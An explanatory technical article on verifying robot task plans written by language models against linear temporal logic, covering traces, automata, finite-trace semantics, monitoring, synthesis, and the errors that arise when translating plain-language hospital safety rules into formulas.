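# Checking robot plans written by language models against temporal logic

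## What does it mean to check a robot's plan with temporal logic?

A robot that takes instructions in everyday language has to turn a request such as "deliver the medicine to the ward" into actions it can perform. Since 2022, many research systems have used a large language model for this. The model receives the instruction and a fixed list of the robot's skills (go to, pick up, put down) and writes a sequence of them. Such a system is called a language-model planner, and the sequence is called a task plan. A plan can look sensible and still break a rule of the building, for example by having the robot deliver the medicine without ever disinfecting itself. To catch such errors, some methods write the rules in a formal language, usually linear temporal logic (LTL), and use an ordinary algorithm to check the plan against them. LTL has a handful of operators for order and time, such as "always",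 "eventually" and "until", each with an exact mathematical meaning. Two programs that correctly apply the same formula to the same record of events must therefore reach the same verdict. There is no such guarantee when a language model checks the plan against rules written in English.

According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977 to reason about concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time and interact. In the 2000s, roboticists began using algorithms to compute a robot's behaviour from a temporal logic formula, so that the behaviour was correct by construction. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) cites work by Kloetzer and Belta from 2008 and by Kress-Gazit and colleagues from 2009. But few robot users can write the formulas this approach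 requires. From 2022 on, language-model planners such as SayCan accepted instructions in plain English but did not guarantee correct behaviour. Systems that check such plans against LTL are an attempt to combine plain-English instructions with that guarantee.

### From a list of actions to a trace

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical task plan for putting a book on the bookshelf: walk to the bedside table, find the book, grab the book, walk to the bookshelf, put the book in the bookshelf, done. The planner wrote one action at a time, and the system matched each action to an available skill before the planner wrote the next. The plan contains no path, speed or joint angle, because other software computes the motion later.

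A list of commands cannot be checked on its own against a rule such as "never enter the operating room", because it does not state where the robot will be. A transition model supplies that information. In the simplest version, which Tumova and colleagues define formally, the model consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a function that gives the next state for each state and action. It also has a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the robot is in the ward", and a labelling function *L* that assigns to every state the propositions true in it. Running the plan through the model produces a path of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Applying *L* to each state turns the path into a sequence of sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, called the trace.

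The check uses only the trace, so if no proposition covers wet floors, they cannot affect the verdict. The quality of the labels matters just as much, and their source varies. Yang and colleagues read the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator in their simulated household, but on a real robot they relied on a stored graph from a scan of the room.

Propositions can describe actions or states, and confusing the two can easily produce a rule that misses its purpose. "The robot is told to go to the ward" describes an action, while "The robot is in the ward" describes a state. If a locked door keeps the robot out, the first is true and the second is false. A robot can also enter a room without being told to, as when it is sent to the ward and the shortest route leads through the operating room. A rule that only bans commands to enter the operating room would allow this plan.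 To reject it, the rule must ban being in the operating room, and the model must be detailed enough to include the rooms along the route. Action propositions are easy to label because the software records each command it issues. People usually care about state propositions, but their labels are only as reliable as the map, simulator or camera used to produce them.

Both conventions appear in the literature. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali) describes DECLARE, a language for business processes in which every proposition stands for a task and exactly one task happens at each instant. For planning, the paper divides propositions into actions and fluents, which are facts whose truth changes as the world evolves. It connects the two with formulas stating that if φ holds now and action *a* leads to the next instant, then ψ holds there. Each such formula is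 an assumption about the world. For example, "After go to ward, the robot is in the ward" is false if the door is locked.

### Three rules for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital gives its delivery robot these rules:

- the operating-room rule, `G ¬operating_room`: never be in the operating room;
- the disinfection rule, `(¬ward) W disinfected`: do not be in the ward before disinfecting;
- the delivery rule, `G (medicine_taken → F medicine_delivered)`: whenever the robot takes medicine, it delivers it at that moment or later.

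The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) have their usual meaning. The capital letters are the temporal operators. The table gives their meaning at position *i* of an infinite trace, the kind of trace for which LTL was originally defined. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0.

| Formula | Holds at position *i* when |
|---|---|
| `p` | the set at position *i* contains the proposition `p` |
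| `X φ` (next) | φ holds at position *i* + 1 |
| `φ U ψ` (until) | ψ holds at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and φ holds at every position from *i* to *j* − 1 |
| `F φ` (eventually) | φ holds at *i* or at some later position |
| `G φ` (always) | φ holds at *i* and at every later position |
| `φ W ψ` (weak until) | `φ U ψ` holds, or φ holds at *i* and for ever after |

Next and until are enough to define the other temporal operators. `F φ` abbreviates `true U φ`, and `G φ` abbreviates `¬F ¬φ`. The order of the symbols changes the meaning. `G ¬operating_room` means the robot must never be in the operating room, while `¬G operating_room` only requires the robot to be outside it at least once.

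U (until) requires its second part to come true at some point, while W (weak until) does not. `(¬ward) U disinfected` would therefore oblige the robot to disinfect even if it never goes near the ward. The English word "before" can mean either, and Yang and colleagues use both in their examples. Their formula for not picking up the pie before the fish is put away uses U, so a robot that leaves the pie alone must still put the fish away. They use W in their formula for not going to the bedside table before the bookshelf.

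The disinfection rule has another gap that is harder to see in its English version. Once `disinfected` has been true at one position, the rule stays satisfied, so a robot that disinfects at eight in the morning may visit wards all day. A hospital that wants a fresh disinfection for every visit could write `G (ward → disinfected)` and have the labelling function switch `disinfected` off whenever the robot leaves a ward. Part of the rule would then be in the labelling function, and someone who reads only the formula would miss it.

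LTL describes the order of steps but does not measure time or distance. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies similar operators to measured quantities over intervals of clock time, as in "stay at least 1 metre from people for the next 10 seconds".

### Safety properties, and plans that end

The technical term "safety property" is narrower than the everyday sense in which hospital staff would probably call all three rules safety rules. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define it using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trace after which every continuation violates the formula. A formula expresses a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so every violation shows after finitely many steps. A formula expresses a co-safe property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, after which every continuation satisfies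 the formula. Reaching a goal, as in `F medicine_delivered`, is co-safe.

The operating-room rule is a safety property because a single step with the robot in the wrong room violates it, whatever happens later. The disinfection rule is also a safety property. On infinite traces, the delivery rule is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. A robot that holds undelivered medicine might still deliver it later, and a robot that has delivered every box so far might take another and never deliver it. In *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart propose monitors for partially observed systems that return one of three verdicts: true, false or inconclusive. For the delivery rule, such a monitor would return "inconclusive" after every step.

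Task plans end, however, and this changes the picture. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define a language-model agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it by LTL on finite traces, usually written LTLf. The syntax stays the same. In the definition by De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, the positions simply stop at a last one, so "always" means until the end of the trace and "eventually" means no later than its end. The delivery rule now gets a definite answer: a plan that stops with medicine taken and undelivered violates it. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) contains the same observation in general form, that a formula with only infinite counterexamples under LTL can have finite ones under LTLf. (A counterexample is a trace, or part of one, that shows the violation.)

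Other formulas change meaning on finite traces without any visible sign. On an infinite trace, `G F kitchen` requires a robot to visit the kitchen infinitely often, and Tumova and colleagues use it for periodic surveillance. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it only requires the plan to end in the kitchen. `F G kitchen`, which on an infinite trace means that the robot eventually stays in the kitchen for good, reduces to the same requirement on a finite one.

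`X φ` ("next φ") is false at the last position of a finite trace, whatever φ is, because there is no next position. For example, the hygiene rule `G (isolation → X ¬kitchen)` is meant to forbid going straight from the isolation room to the kitchen, but it also forbids the robot from finishing its plan in the isolation room. Using the weak next operator instead fixes this. *DeepDFA* (2026) gives it as `N φ = ¬X ¬φ`, which means that if there is a next position, φ holds in it.

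De Giacomo and colleagues found that published planning work had not clearly distinguished the two readings, and they built a small example in which the shortcut fails. In a hospital version of it, the robot must visit the pharmacy at least once, follow every pharmacy visit with a ward visit and every ward visit with a pharmacy visit, and never be in both at once. A robot that shuttles between the two forever satisfies these rules, but no finite plan can. A checker that applies an automaton made for infinite traces to finite plans, unchanged, would still accept some of them.

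They also give a test for when the blurring is harmless. A formula passes if its verdict never changes when a finite trace is extended with an infinite tail in which every ordinary proposition is false. The patterns behind the disinfection and delivery rules pass. The operating-room rule also passes, because the robot is not in the operating room anywhere in the tail. A positive rule such as `G door_closed` fails, because the tail makes `door_closed` false.

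### The automaton, and two plans

Software usually translates the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them, rather than working from these definitions directly. As *NeuroSTAR* (2026) explains, LTL formulas compile to Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often, while LTLf formulas compile to deterministic finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton is easy to use. It starts in one state, reads the set of true propositions at each position of the trace, moves to exactly one next state each time, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state.

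The automaton for the disinfection rule has three states, "waiting", "released" and "violated", and begins in "waiting". If `disinfected` is true at the current position, it moves to "released". If `ward` is true and `disinfected` is false, it moves to "violated". If neither is true, it remains in "waiting". Once it reaches "released" or "violated", it stays there. "Released" is an accepting state, and so is "waiting", because a robot that has neither disinfected nor entered the ward has not broken the rule.

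The operating-room rule needs two states, "intact" and "violated". The delivery rule needs an accepting state, "clear", and a non-accepting state, "pending". Taking medicine without delivering it at the same position leads to "pending", and a delivery leads back to "clear". Combining all three rules yields an automaton with only five states: the four combinations of waiting or released with clear or pending, plus one trap state shared by all irreparable violations. In the worst case, however, the size of the deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023). The rules people write for robots tend to be short and separable, which helps keep the automaton small.

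In this example, the robot starts in the pharmacy. `medicine_taken` is true at the position right after a pick-up, `medicine_delivered` is true at the position right after the robot puts the medicine down in the ward, and `disinfected` is true from the disinfection onwards. A good five-step plan produces the following trace.

| Position | Action just taken | True propositions | Disinfection rule | Delivery rule |
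|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | none | waiting | clear |
| 1 | pick up medicine | `medicine_taken` | waiting | pending |
| 2 | go to disinfection station | none | waiting | pending |
| 3 | disinfect | `disinfected` | released | pending |
| 4 | go to ward | `ward`, `disinfected` | released | pending |
| 5 | put down medicine | `ward`, `disinfected`, `medicine_delivered` | released | clear |

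The robot never enters the operating room, so that automaton stays in "intact". All three automata end in accepting states, so the plan passes. The bad plan is the same length and also includes a disinfection.

| Position | Action just taken | True propositions | Disinfection rule | Delivery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | none | waiting | clear |
| 1 | pick up medicine | `medicine_taken` | waiting | pending |
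| 2 | go to ward | `ward` | violated | pending |
| 3 | go to disinfection station | none | violated | pending |
| 4 | disinfect | `disinfected` | violated | pending |
| 5 | go to ward | `ward`, `disinfected` | violated | pending |

This plan fails two rules in different ways. It violates the disinfection rule at position 2, and no later action can fix that, so the first three rows are the counterexample. It fails the delivery rule only because it stops too soon; a sixth action, "put down medicine", would satisfy that rule.

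The bad plan follows the operating-room rule under these labels, but the model treats "go to disinfection station" as a single step. If the actual route from the ward crosses the operating room, a more detailed model includes a position where `operating_room` is true. The same plan then breaks all three rules, even though the formula hasn't changed.

### Four uses of the same automaton

In the simplest use, shown in the tables, the checker computes the trace of a finished plan, runs the automaton to the end of it and looks at the last state. This all happens before the robot moves, so a failed check wastes only computing time. The result depends entirely on the transition model, because no action has had a real effect yet.

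A monitor runs the automaton alongside the planner or the robot, one step at a time. At each step it checks whether an accepting state is still reachable, because an unfinished trace can be in a non-accepting state without having violated the rule. The delivery rule, for example, is in a non-accepting state after position 1 of the good plan. De Giacomo and colleagues delete in advance every state from which no accepting state can be reached. An action is then legal if it leads to one of the remaining states, a rule is pending if the trace so far does not satisfy it, and the plan may end only when no rule is pending.

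Safety Chip, Yang and colleagues' system, applies essentially this test to each action the language model proposes. In one run, the model put the book on the shelf and signaled that it was finished. The monitor rejected the stop because other rules required the robot to visit the television and deliver some mail after the book was in place.

The automaton can contain a path to an accepting state that the robot cannot follow. If the disinfection station is out of order, for example, the automaton still contains a path from "waiting" through "released" to a completed delivery, so a monitor that checks only the automaton will let the robot pick up the medicine. The robot then cannot enter the ward, and it cannot stop without breaking the delivery rule. To block the pick-up, the monitor must search the automaton and the transition model together.

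Restricting generation means checking the plan while the language model writes it. As the model chooses its next words, a program assigns zero probability to any continuation that leads into the trap state. After "pick up medicine", the model may continue "go to" with "disinfection station" but not with "ward", so it never writes the bad plan above. The planner SELP works this way.

Finally, an algorithm can do without a language model's plan and synthesise one from the formula. Tumova and colleagues describe the procedure for infinite behaviour in four steps:

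1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. Combine it with the transition model into a product automaton, each state of which pairs a state of the robot's world with a state of the formula's automaton.
3. Treat the product as a graph and search it for a "lasso", a path that leads into a loop through an accepting state.
4. Read off the robot's actions along that path.

For finite plans, the search only has to reach an accepting state. If an exhaustive search finds no plan, then none in the model being searched satisfies the formula. A language model's failure to produce a plan doesn't prove this.

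Synthesis from the three hospital rules alone returns the empty plan. The rules are all prohibitions or conditional duties, so a robot satisfies them by staying in the pharmacy and doing nothing. It never enters the operating room, never reaches the ward undisinfected and never takes medicine it might fail to deliver. A system can also pass checking and monitoring by standing still, so experiments in this field need to count completed tasks as well as violations. Adding the goal `F medicine_delivered` rules out the empty plan, and the shortest remaining plan in this model is the good one in the table.

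Synthesis requires the task itself, as well as the rules, to be written as a formula. That is easy for "Deliver the medicine" but hard for "Tidy up a bit before the visitors come", and requests like the second are the reason to use a language model. Hybrid designs such as RoboGuard let a language model propose the plan and use synthesis to replace plans that conflict with the safety formulas.

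## How are safety rules in plain language turned into formulas?

All four uses of the automaton start from a formula, but hospital staff write rules as sentences. For example, a translator has to turn "Do not enter the children's ward before visiting the disinfection station" into `(¬ward) W station`, where each proposition is true while the robot is in that place. If the translation is wrong, the checker will enforce the wrong rule. Most recent systems use a language model to translate, and use other programs or the user to prevent or catch its mistakes.

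### Lifting and grounding

The translator has to work out which places in the robot's map the words refer to, and what the sentence requires about order. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, present a system called Lang2LTL that handles these two problems separately. It would process the ward rule as follows:

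1. GPT-4, prompted with examples, copies out the phrases that refer to places: "the children's ward" and "the disinfection station".
2. A program matches each phrase to an entry in the map. An embedding model turns the phrase *r* and the stored description *z* of every entry into vectors e(r) and e(z). The program picks the entry with the highest cosine similarity, e(r)·e(z) / (‖e(r)‖ ‖e(z)‖). Here it picks `ward` and `station`.
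3. The program replaces the phrases with placeholders: "Do not enter A before visiting B." This step is called lifting.
4. A second language model translates the lifted sentence into `(¬A) W B`.
5. The program puts the propositions back, which gives `(¬ward) W station`.

The model in step 4 receives no ward or street names. It needs only ten operators and five placeholders, so it can learn from sentences about any building or city, and a new hospital only has to supply a new map.

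Step 2 has weaknesses that matter for safety rules. It always picks the most similar entry, even if the map contains no disinfection station. If two entries fit equally well, Lang2LTL chooses one at random, so in a hospital with two children's wards the rule might protect only one of them. The system also doesn't resolve pronouns such as "it". Because both propositions describe locations, a robot can satisfy the formula by driving to the station and leaving without disinfecting itself.

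Liu and colleagues tested Lang2LTL on commands about landmarks in 21 cities. Steps 1 and 2 each reached about 98% accuracy, but the whole system produced the right formula for only 81.83% of the commands, so most of the errors probably arose in step 4. In a later test with a walking robot, they traced all the failures to that step.

### Examples and training pairs

The simplest way to prepare a model for step 4 is to put a few solved examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs such as "visit b" and `F b`. Examples help current models only a little with general translation. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues added six examples to the prompt, and the accuracy of five models rose by 0.4 to 4 percentage points.

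Examples can have a much larger effect when they closely resemble the sentence being translated. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) built a toolchain for small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own computers. For each new sentence, LTLGuard searches a collection of lifted sentence-formula pairs and adds the most similar ones to the prompt.

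In the test sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually," the condition can mean that neither a nor b holds or that they do not both hold. The model used the reading stored with a near-duplicate in the collection, but switched to the other reading when the near-duplicate was absent. When Andresel and colleagues changed the stored formula, the output changed too. A hospital could use this deliberately by storing "Do not enter A before visiting B" with `(¬A) W B`, so that the model tends to translate "before" the same way each time. A mistake in the stored formula would spread to other translations in the same way.

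Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on sentence-formula pairs, requires far more data. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 English commands for 47 formula patterns and swapped the placeholders around to obtain 49,655 sentences. For *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with formulas instead. Their program generated random formulas from a grammar and converted each into stiff, structured English, which GPT-3.5 then paraphrased. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,662 such pairs.

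Pairs are easy to generate, but the paraphrase can lose the formula's meaning, and a model trained on such a pair learns the wrong translation. Bayat and colleagues built a test set in a similar way. They inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases in the set.

Fine-tuned models also struggle with sentence structures missing from their training data. Wu and colleagues retrained Lang2LTL's translator on a newer model. The retrained translator scored 94.0% on an older set of navigation commands but 10.8% on their own drone commands, whose formulas are nested almost twice as deeply as those in older datasets.

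### Preventing malformed formulas

A language model writing a formula can drop a parenthesis or leave an operator without its second part. Lang2LTL reduces the risk by putting each operator before the parts it applies to, so that `(¬A) W B` becomes `W ! A B` and needs no parentheses. It can also use constrained decoding, which limits the model at each step to symbols that the grammar allows.

Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues (2025), in *LTLCodeGen*, take advantage of the fact that language models have seen far more Python than temporal logic. Their system first replaces the names of objects with identifiers from the map. The model then writes a short program that builds the formula from ready-made functions. For the ward rule, a correct program would be:

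```python
def ward_rule():
    ward = ap("object_1")
    station = ap("object_2")
    never_enters = ltl_always(ltl_not(ward))
    waits = ltl_until(ltl_not(ward), station)
    return ltl_or(never_enters, waits)
```

LTLCodeGen runs the program. If Python reports an error, the system sends the code and the error message back to the model for another attempt. The functions handle the syntax, so a program that runs without errors produces a well-formed formula. The published prompt lists no function for weak until (W), so the program above needs two cases. If the model returned only `waits`, the formula would still be well-formed, but it would use U instead of W.

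LTLGuard uses constrained decoding to limit the small model to symbols that the LTL grammar allows. A parser then reads the result and returns any error to the model. Finally, a program called BLACK checks whether at least one trace can satisfy all the rules together. If none can, BLACK returns a conflicting subset of the rules, which LTLGuard shows to the engineer and feeds back to the model.

This last check can sometimes expose a mistranslation. Suppose the disinfection station is closed for a day and the hospital adds `G ¬station`. The correct ward rule still lets the robot work elsewhere. But if the translator wrote `(¬ward) U station`, the two rules contradict each other, and BLACK reports the conflict. When the station is open, the rules don't conflict, so the check misses the same mistake. BLACK looks for infinite traces, so it can accept a set of rules that no finite plan satisfies.

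*AutoTAMP* (2023) applies re-prompting to STL, the logic of measured quantities and clock time. A language model translates the instruction into an STL formula, and a solver computes a trajectory from it. If the ward rule also required the robot to spend 30 seconds at the station, starting within the first ten minutes, the formula could be `(¬in_ward) U_[0,600] (G_[0,30] at_station)`, where `at_station` stands for a comparison such as "the distance to the station is at most 1 metre". The model can make more mistakes in STL than in LTL because it also has to choose the distance and the time intervals.

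If the model leaves out the end of an interval, a parser can report the error, and the model can correct it when prompted again. A formula with 30 minutes in place of 30 seconds still parses, so finding that error requires comparing the formula with the instruction. *AutoTAMP* uses language models to check translations as well as to produce them. A model may notice the wrong unit on a second look, but if it misunderstood "before" while translating, it may well misunderstand it again while checking.

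### Well-formed but wrong

A parser accepts all of these translations of the ward rule:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `(¬ward) W station` | the robot stays out of the ward until it has visited the station, if it ever does |
| `(¬ward) U station` | the same, and the robot must visit the station at some point |
| `(¬station) W ward` | the robot stays away from the station until it has visited the ward |
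| `¬ward` | the robot does not start in the ward |
| `G (ward → F station)` | whenever the robot is in the ward, it visits the station then or later |

Only the first is correct. The third would send an undisinfected robot into the ward. The fourth contains a mistake that Andresel and colleagues also observed in their model's output, although it looks like a typing error. For "p and q should not be both true", their model wrote `¬(p ∧ q)`. Without a `G` in front, this formula applies only to the first position of the trace.

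Methods that guarantee valid syntax can make errors harder to spot, because a parser stops malformed formulas before the robot moves but lets well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning through to the planner. Rabiei and colleagues tested 15 tasks that required a particular order or repeated visits. When the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote formulas directly, it got 2 tasks right, produced malformed formulas for 9 and produced well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning for 4. With LTLCodeGen, which guarantees valid syntax, it got 4 right and produced no malformed formulas, but 11 had the wrong meaning. The larger GPT-4o got all 15 right with LTLCodeGen.

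### Taking a vote

SELP tries to catch errors of meaning by translating the same sentence many times. For each sentence, a language model writes 20 explanations and paraphrases, and the fine-tuned translator produces 10 formulas from each. A program then uses the software library Spot to group the 200 formulas by semantic equivalence. For example, exactly the same traces satisfy `(¬ward) W station` and `G ¬ward ∨ ((¬ward) U station)`, so they count as votes for the same rule. SELP selects the rule with the most votes.

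In Wu and colleagues' tests, voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone tasks and from 87.4% to 95.2% on tabletop tasks. They argue that a model with over 50% accuracy can provide high confidence through majority voting. To see why, suppose each formula is correct with probability 0.6, independently of all the others. In the worst case, all the wrong formulas agree with each other, so the correct group needs more than half the votes. With an odd number of votes *n*, the probability that it gets them is

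P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(n−k), summed over all k greater than n/2.

With three votes, for example, P(3) = 0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.648. More votes help further:

| Independent votes | Probability that the majority is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 101 | 98% |

With 200 votes the probability is above 99%. If the wrong formulas differ from each other, the correct group can win with fewer than half the votes.

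SELP's 200 votes are not independent, however, because ten formulas come from each paraphrase, and a bad paraphrase can make all ten wrong. If each group of ten always agreed, there would be only 20 independent votes, and the majority would be correct about 81% of the time, with ties broken at random.

A misreading that all the paraphrases share is worse, because voting cannot correct it. Suppose the model interprets the ward rule as an order to visit the station first. Its paraphrases will then include sentences like "Go to the disinfection station, and only then enter the ward." The translator may convert all 20 paraphrases correctly and still return 200 formulas equivalent to `(¬ward) U station`, or to a stricter rule that also requires a ward visit. The vote would be unanimous but wrong, even with 2,000 formulas.

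The argument therefore depends on the accuracy for each sentence, and a high average is not enough. A translator that always gets six sentences out of ten right and always misreads the other four in the same way has an average accuracy of 60%, and no number of votes will change that. Real translators make both consistent errors like these and scattered errors, which a vote can remove. On the drone tasks, voting cut the error rate from 11.6% to 2.0%, so most of the errors there were scattered.

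Those results may not carry over to rules written by hospital staff. Wu and colleagues generated the test sentences for the drone and tabletop tasks from formulas and used GPT-4 to paraphrase them, so each sentence started with one definite meaning. A person who writes "before" may not have decided whether they mean U or W.

### A guaranteed success rate

A user can't tell from a unanimous vote how often unanimous votes are wrong. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate this in *ConformalNL2LTL* from sentences whose correct formulas are known. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's raw confidence into a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

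Their system builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks a language model several times for the next operator or proposition, discards invalid answers and merges synonyms. The share of the remaining answers that name a symbol serves as the model's confidence in it. The system then needs a threshold below which it can discard a symbol. It gets one by calibration:

1. People collect *D* sentences typical of those the robot will receive and write the correct formula for each.
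2. For each sentence, the system finds the step at which the correct symbol received its smallest share of the answers, from either of two language models. The sentence's score is 1 minus that share, so a high score means that a model was close to missing the correct symbol.
3. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate α. The system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉, called q.
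4. When translating new sentences, the system keeps every symbol whose share is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration sentences and α = 0.05, q is the 95th score. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps every symbol that appears in at least 20% of the answers.

Suppose the system has written `(¬ward)` and weak until (W) is a permitted operator. Seven of ten answers continue with U and three with W. Both pass the threshold, so the system consults the second language model and keeps only the symbols that both models support. If one symbol remains, the system uses it. If both remain, the user chooses between them. If none remains, or if the user sees that the correct symbol is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

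In one comparison, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%. Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% in their experiments.

Calibration also offers some protection against shared misreadings, which voting does not. If the models never suggest the correct symbol for a calibration sentence, that sentence receives the worst possible score of 1. If this happens often enough, q rises to 1 and the system can no longer rule anything out. The system can still miss misreadings that are rare among the calibration sentences. For example, if all ten answers for the ward rule are U, it writes U without asking anyone.

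The guarantee is that the finished formula is semantically equivalent to the instruction with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is an average over scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the calibration examples, where each scenario consists of an instruction and a list of robot skills. It gives no separate assurance about the ward rule. A hospital that translates 20 rules at 95% should expect up to one wrong formula on average. If errors are independent and occur at exactly that rate, the chance that all 20 formulas are right is about 36%.

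The guarantee also depends on new sentences coming from the same distribution as the calibration sentences. A system calibrated on errands such as "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" has no guarantee for prohibitions written by a ward manager. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that their method still performed well on sentences from a different distribution, but they state that such a shift compromises the theoretical guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if whoever writes the calibration formulas understands the sentences as the robot's users do, and if the user answers the system's questions correctly.

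### Asking the person who wrote the rule

Some sentences have no single correct translation. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. The formula can't show which one the writer meant, so some systems ask them.

Bayat and colleagues use back-translation to check the formula. After a language model writes it, a program converts it back into English with fixed templates, such as "always φ holds" for `G φ`, and the user must approve this English version before the system computes a controller. The fixed templates matter because a language model might turn a wrong formula back into the sentence the user expected. A language model does add an explanation, but the user approves only the template text.

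Back-translation makes some errors obvious. If the translator swapped the ward and the station, the user would read that the robot must avoid the station until it has been in the ward. Confusion between U and W is much harder to spot. The template for `φ U ψ` is "φ holds until ψ holds", so `(¬ward) U station` is translated back roughly as "the robot is not in the ward until it is at the station". A nurse would probably approve that sentence, because the English word "until" is as ambiguous as "before". Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user validation on the resulting controllers to future work.

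An example can make the difference clearer than a paraphrase. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a 2025 tool that generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user traces on which they differ. For the ward rule, one such trace is a day when the robot stays in the pharmacy and visits neither the ward nor the station. `(¬ward) W station` allows that day but `(¬ward) U station` forbids it, so the nurse only has to say whether such a day would break the rule.

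## Where does the translation go wrong, and how often?

A trace on which two formulas disagree also shows how a translation error would affect the robot's behavior. If the wrong formula accepts a plan the rule forbids, a patient may come to harm. If it rejects a plan the rule allows, the robot may fail to do useful work or start a task nobody requested.

### Six kinds of error

All the wrong formulas in this table are well-formed. The symbol ↔ means "exactly when".

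| Error | Sentence | Wrong formula | Right formula | Plan on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Stay out of the ward when the nurse and the doctor are not there. | `G ((¬nurse ∧ ¬doctor) → ¬ward)` | `G (¬(nurse ∧ doctor) → ¬ward)`, if the writer wants both present | The robot enters while only the nurse is there. The wrong formula accepts this. |
| Wrong proposition | Do not pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge. | `(¬pie_held) W fish_in_freezer` | `(¬pie_held) W fish_in_fridge` | The robot puts the fish in the freezer and picks up the pie. The wrong formula accepts this. |
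| Wrong operator | The same sentence | `(¬pie_held) U fish_in_fridge` | `(¬pie_held) W fish_in_fridge` | The robot waters the plants and stops. The wrong formula rejects this. |
| Wrong scope | All medicine the robot takes is eventually delivered. | `G F medicine_delivered` | `G (medicine_taken → F medicine_delivered)` | The robot delivers the medicine and returns to its dock. The wrong formula rejects this. |
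| Omitted clause | Stay out of the ward during visiting hours and while patients are asleep. | `G (visiting_hours → ¬ward)` | `G ((visiting_hours ∨ patients_asleep) → ¬ward)` | The robot enters at three in the morning. The wrong formula accepts this. |
| True for the wrong reason | The robot may use the lift except during a fire alarm. | `G (¬alarm → lift_allowed)` | `G (lift_allowed ↔ ¬alarm)` | The alarm sounds, the lift stays open to the robot, and the robot rides it. The wrong formula accepts this. |

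The fridge and freezer example comes from Safety Chip, where Yang and colleagues use the pie sentence to illustrate translation. The sentence mentions a fridge, but the finished formula refers to a freezer. This is harmless if the kitchen has only one cold appliance and the map calls it a freezer, but in a kitchen with both, the robot would enforce a different rule from the one in the sentence.

Andresel and colleagues observed the scope error when they gave the small model Qwen2.5-14B six sentences with the same structure, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every message is eventually delivered". Without the rest of their toolchain, the model translated three correctly and turned the other three into formulas like `G F delivered`. The sentences differed only in their nouns and verbs, so lifting removes this source of error.

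The lift formula fails because logic counts an "if … then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. During an alarm, `¬alarm` is false, so the formula holds whatever the robot is allowed to do. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found this mistake repeatedly in translations of a requirement that permits a manual override except under two conditions. GPT-5 mini, for example, wrote a formula that requires the override to be available when neither condition holds but doesn't restrict it when either does.

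The model can also make mistakes when it combines rules. In one of Andresel and colleagues' tests, it translated every requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". If a hospital robot's plan were checked against `(G ¬operating_room) ∨ ((¬ward) W disinfected)`, the robot could disinfect itself and then drive into the operating room, and the plan would still pass because it satisfies one of the two rules.

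### "Do not do A before B"

Yang and colleagues' pie formula also uses the strong until (U), but their rule about the bedside table and the bookshelf uses the weak until (W), even though the two rules have the same form in English.

The difference matters when the robot tries to stop. Suppose someone asks the robot to go to the bathroom and the pie rule uses U. The robot arrives without touching the pie, and the language model signals that the task is done. The monitor rejects this because the fish is not in the freezer yet. The model then receives an error message about the pie rule, and the robot has to find the fish. If the house contains no fish, no plan can finish.

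With W, the robot may stop in the bathroom. It has left the pie alone, and the rule asks nothing else of it.

Both formulas stop the robot from picking up the pie too early, so both would pass a test that only counts forbidden pick-ups. Finding the difference requires a task that involves neither pie nor fish.

### How models do on random formulas

To measure how often errors occur, Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark from random formulas. Their program generated candidates with up to ten propositions and discarded any that no trace satisfies, that are trivial, or that repeat the meaning of an earlier one, which left 897. For 578 of these, the program added an equivalent version with the negations moved directly in front of the propositions, for a total of 1,475 formulas. Fixed templates turned each formula into stiff English, and three language models each paraphrased the result, giving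 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula.

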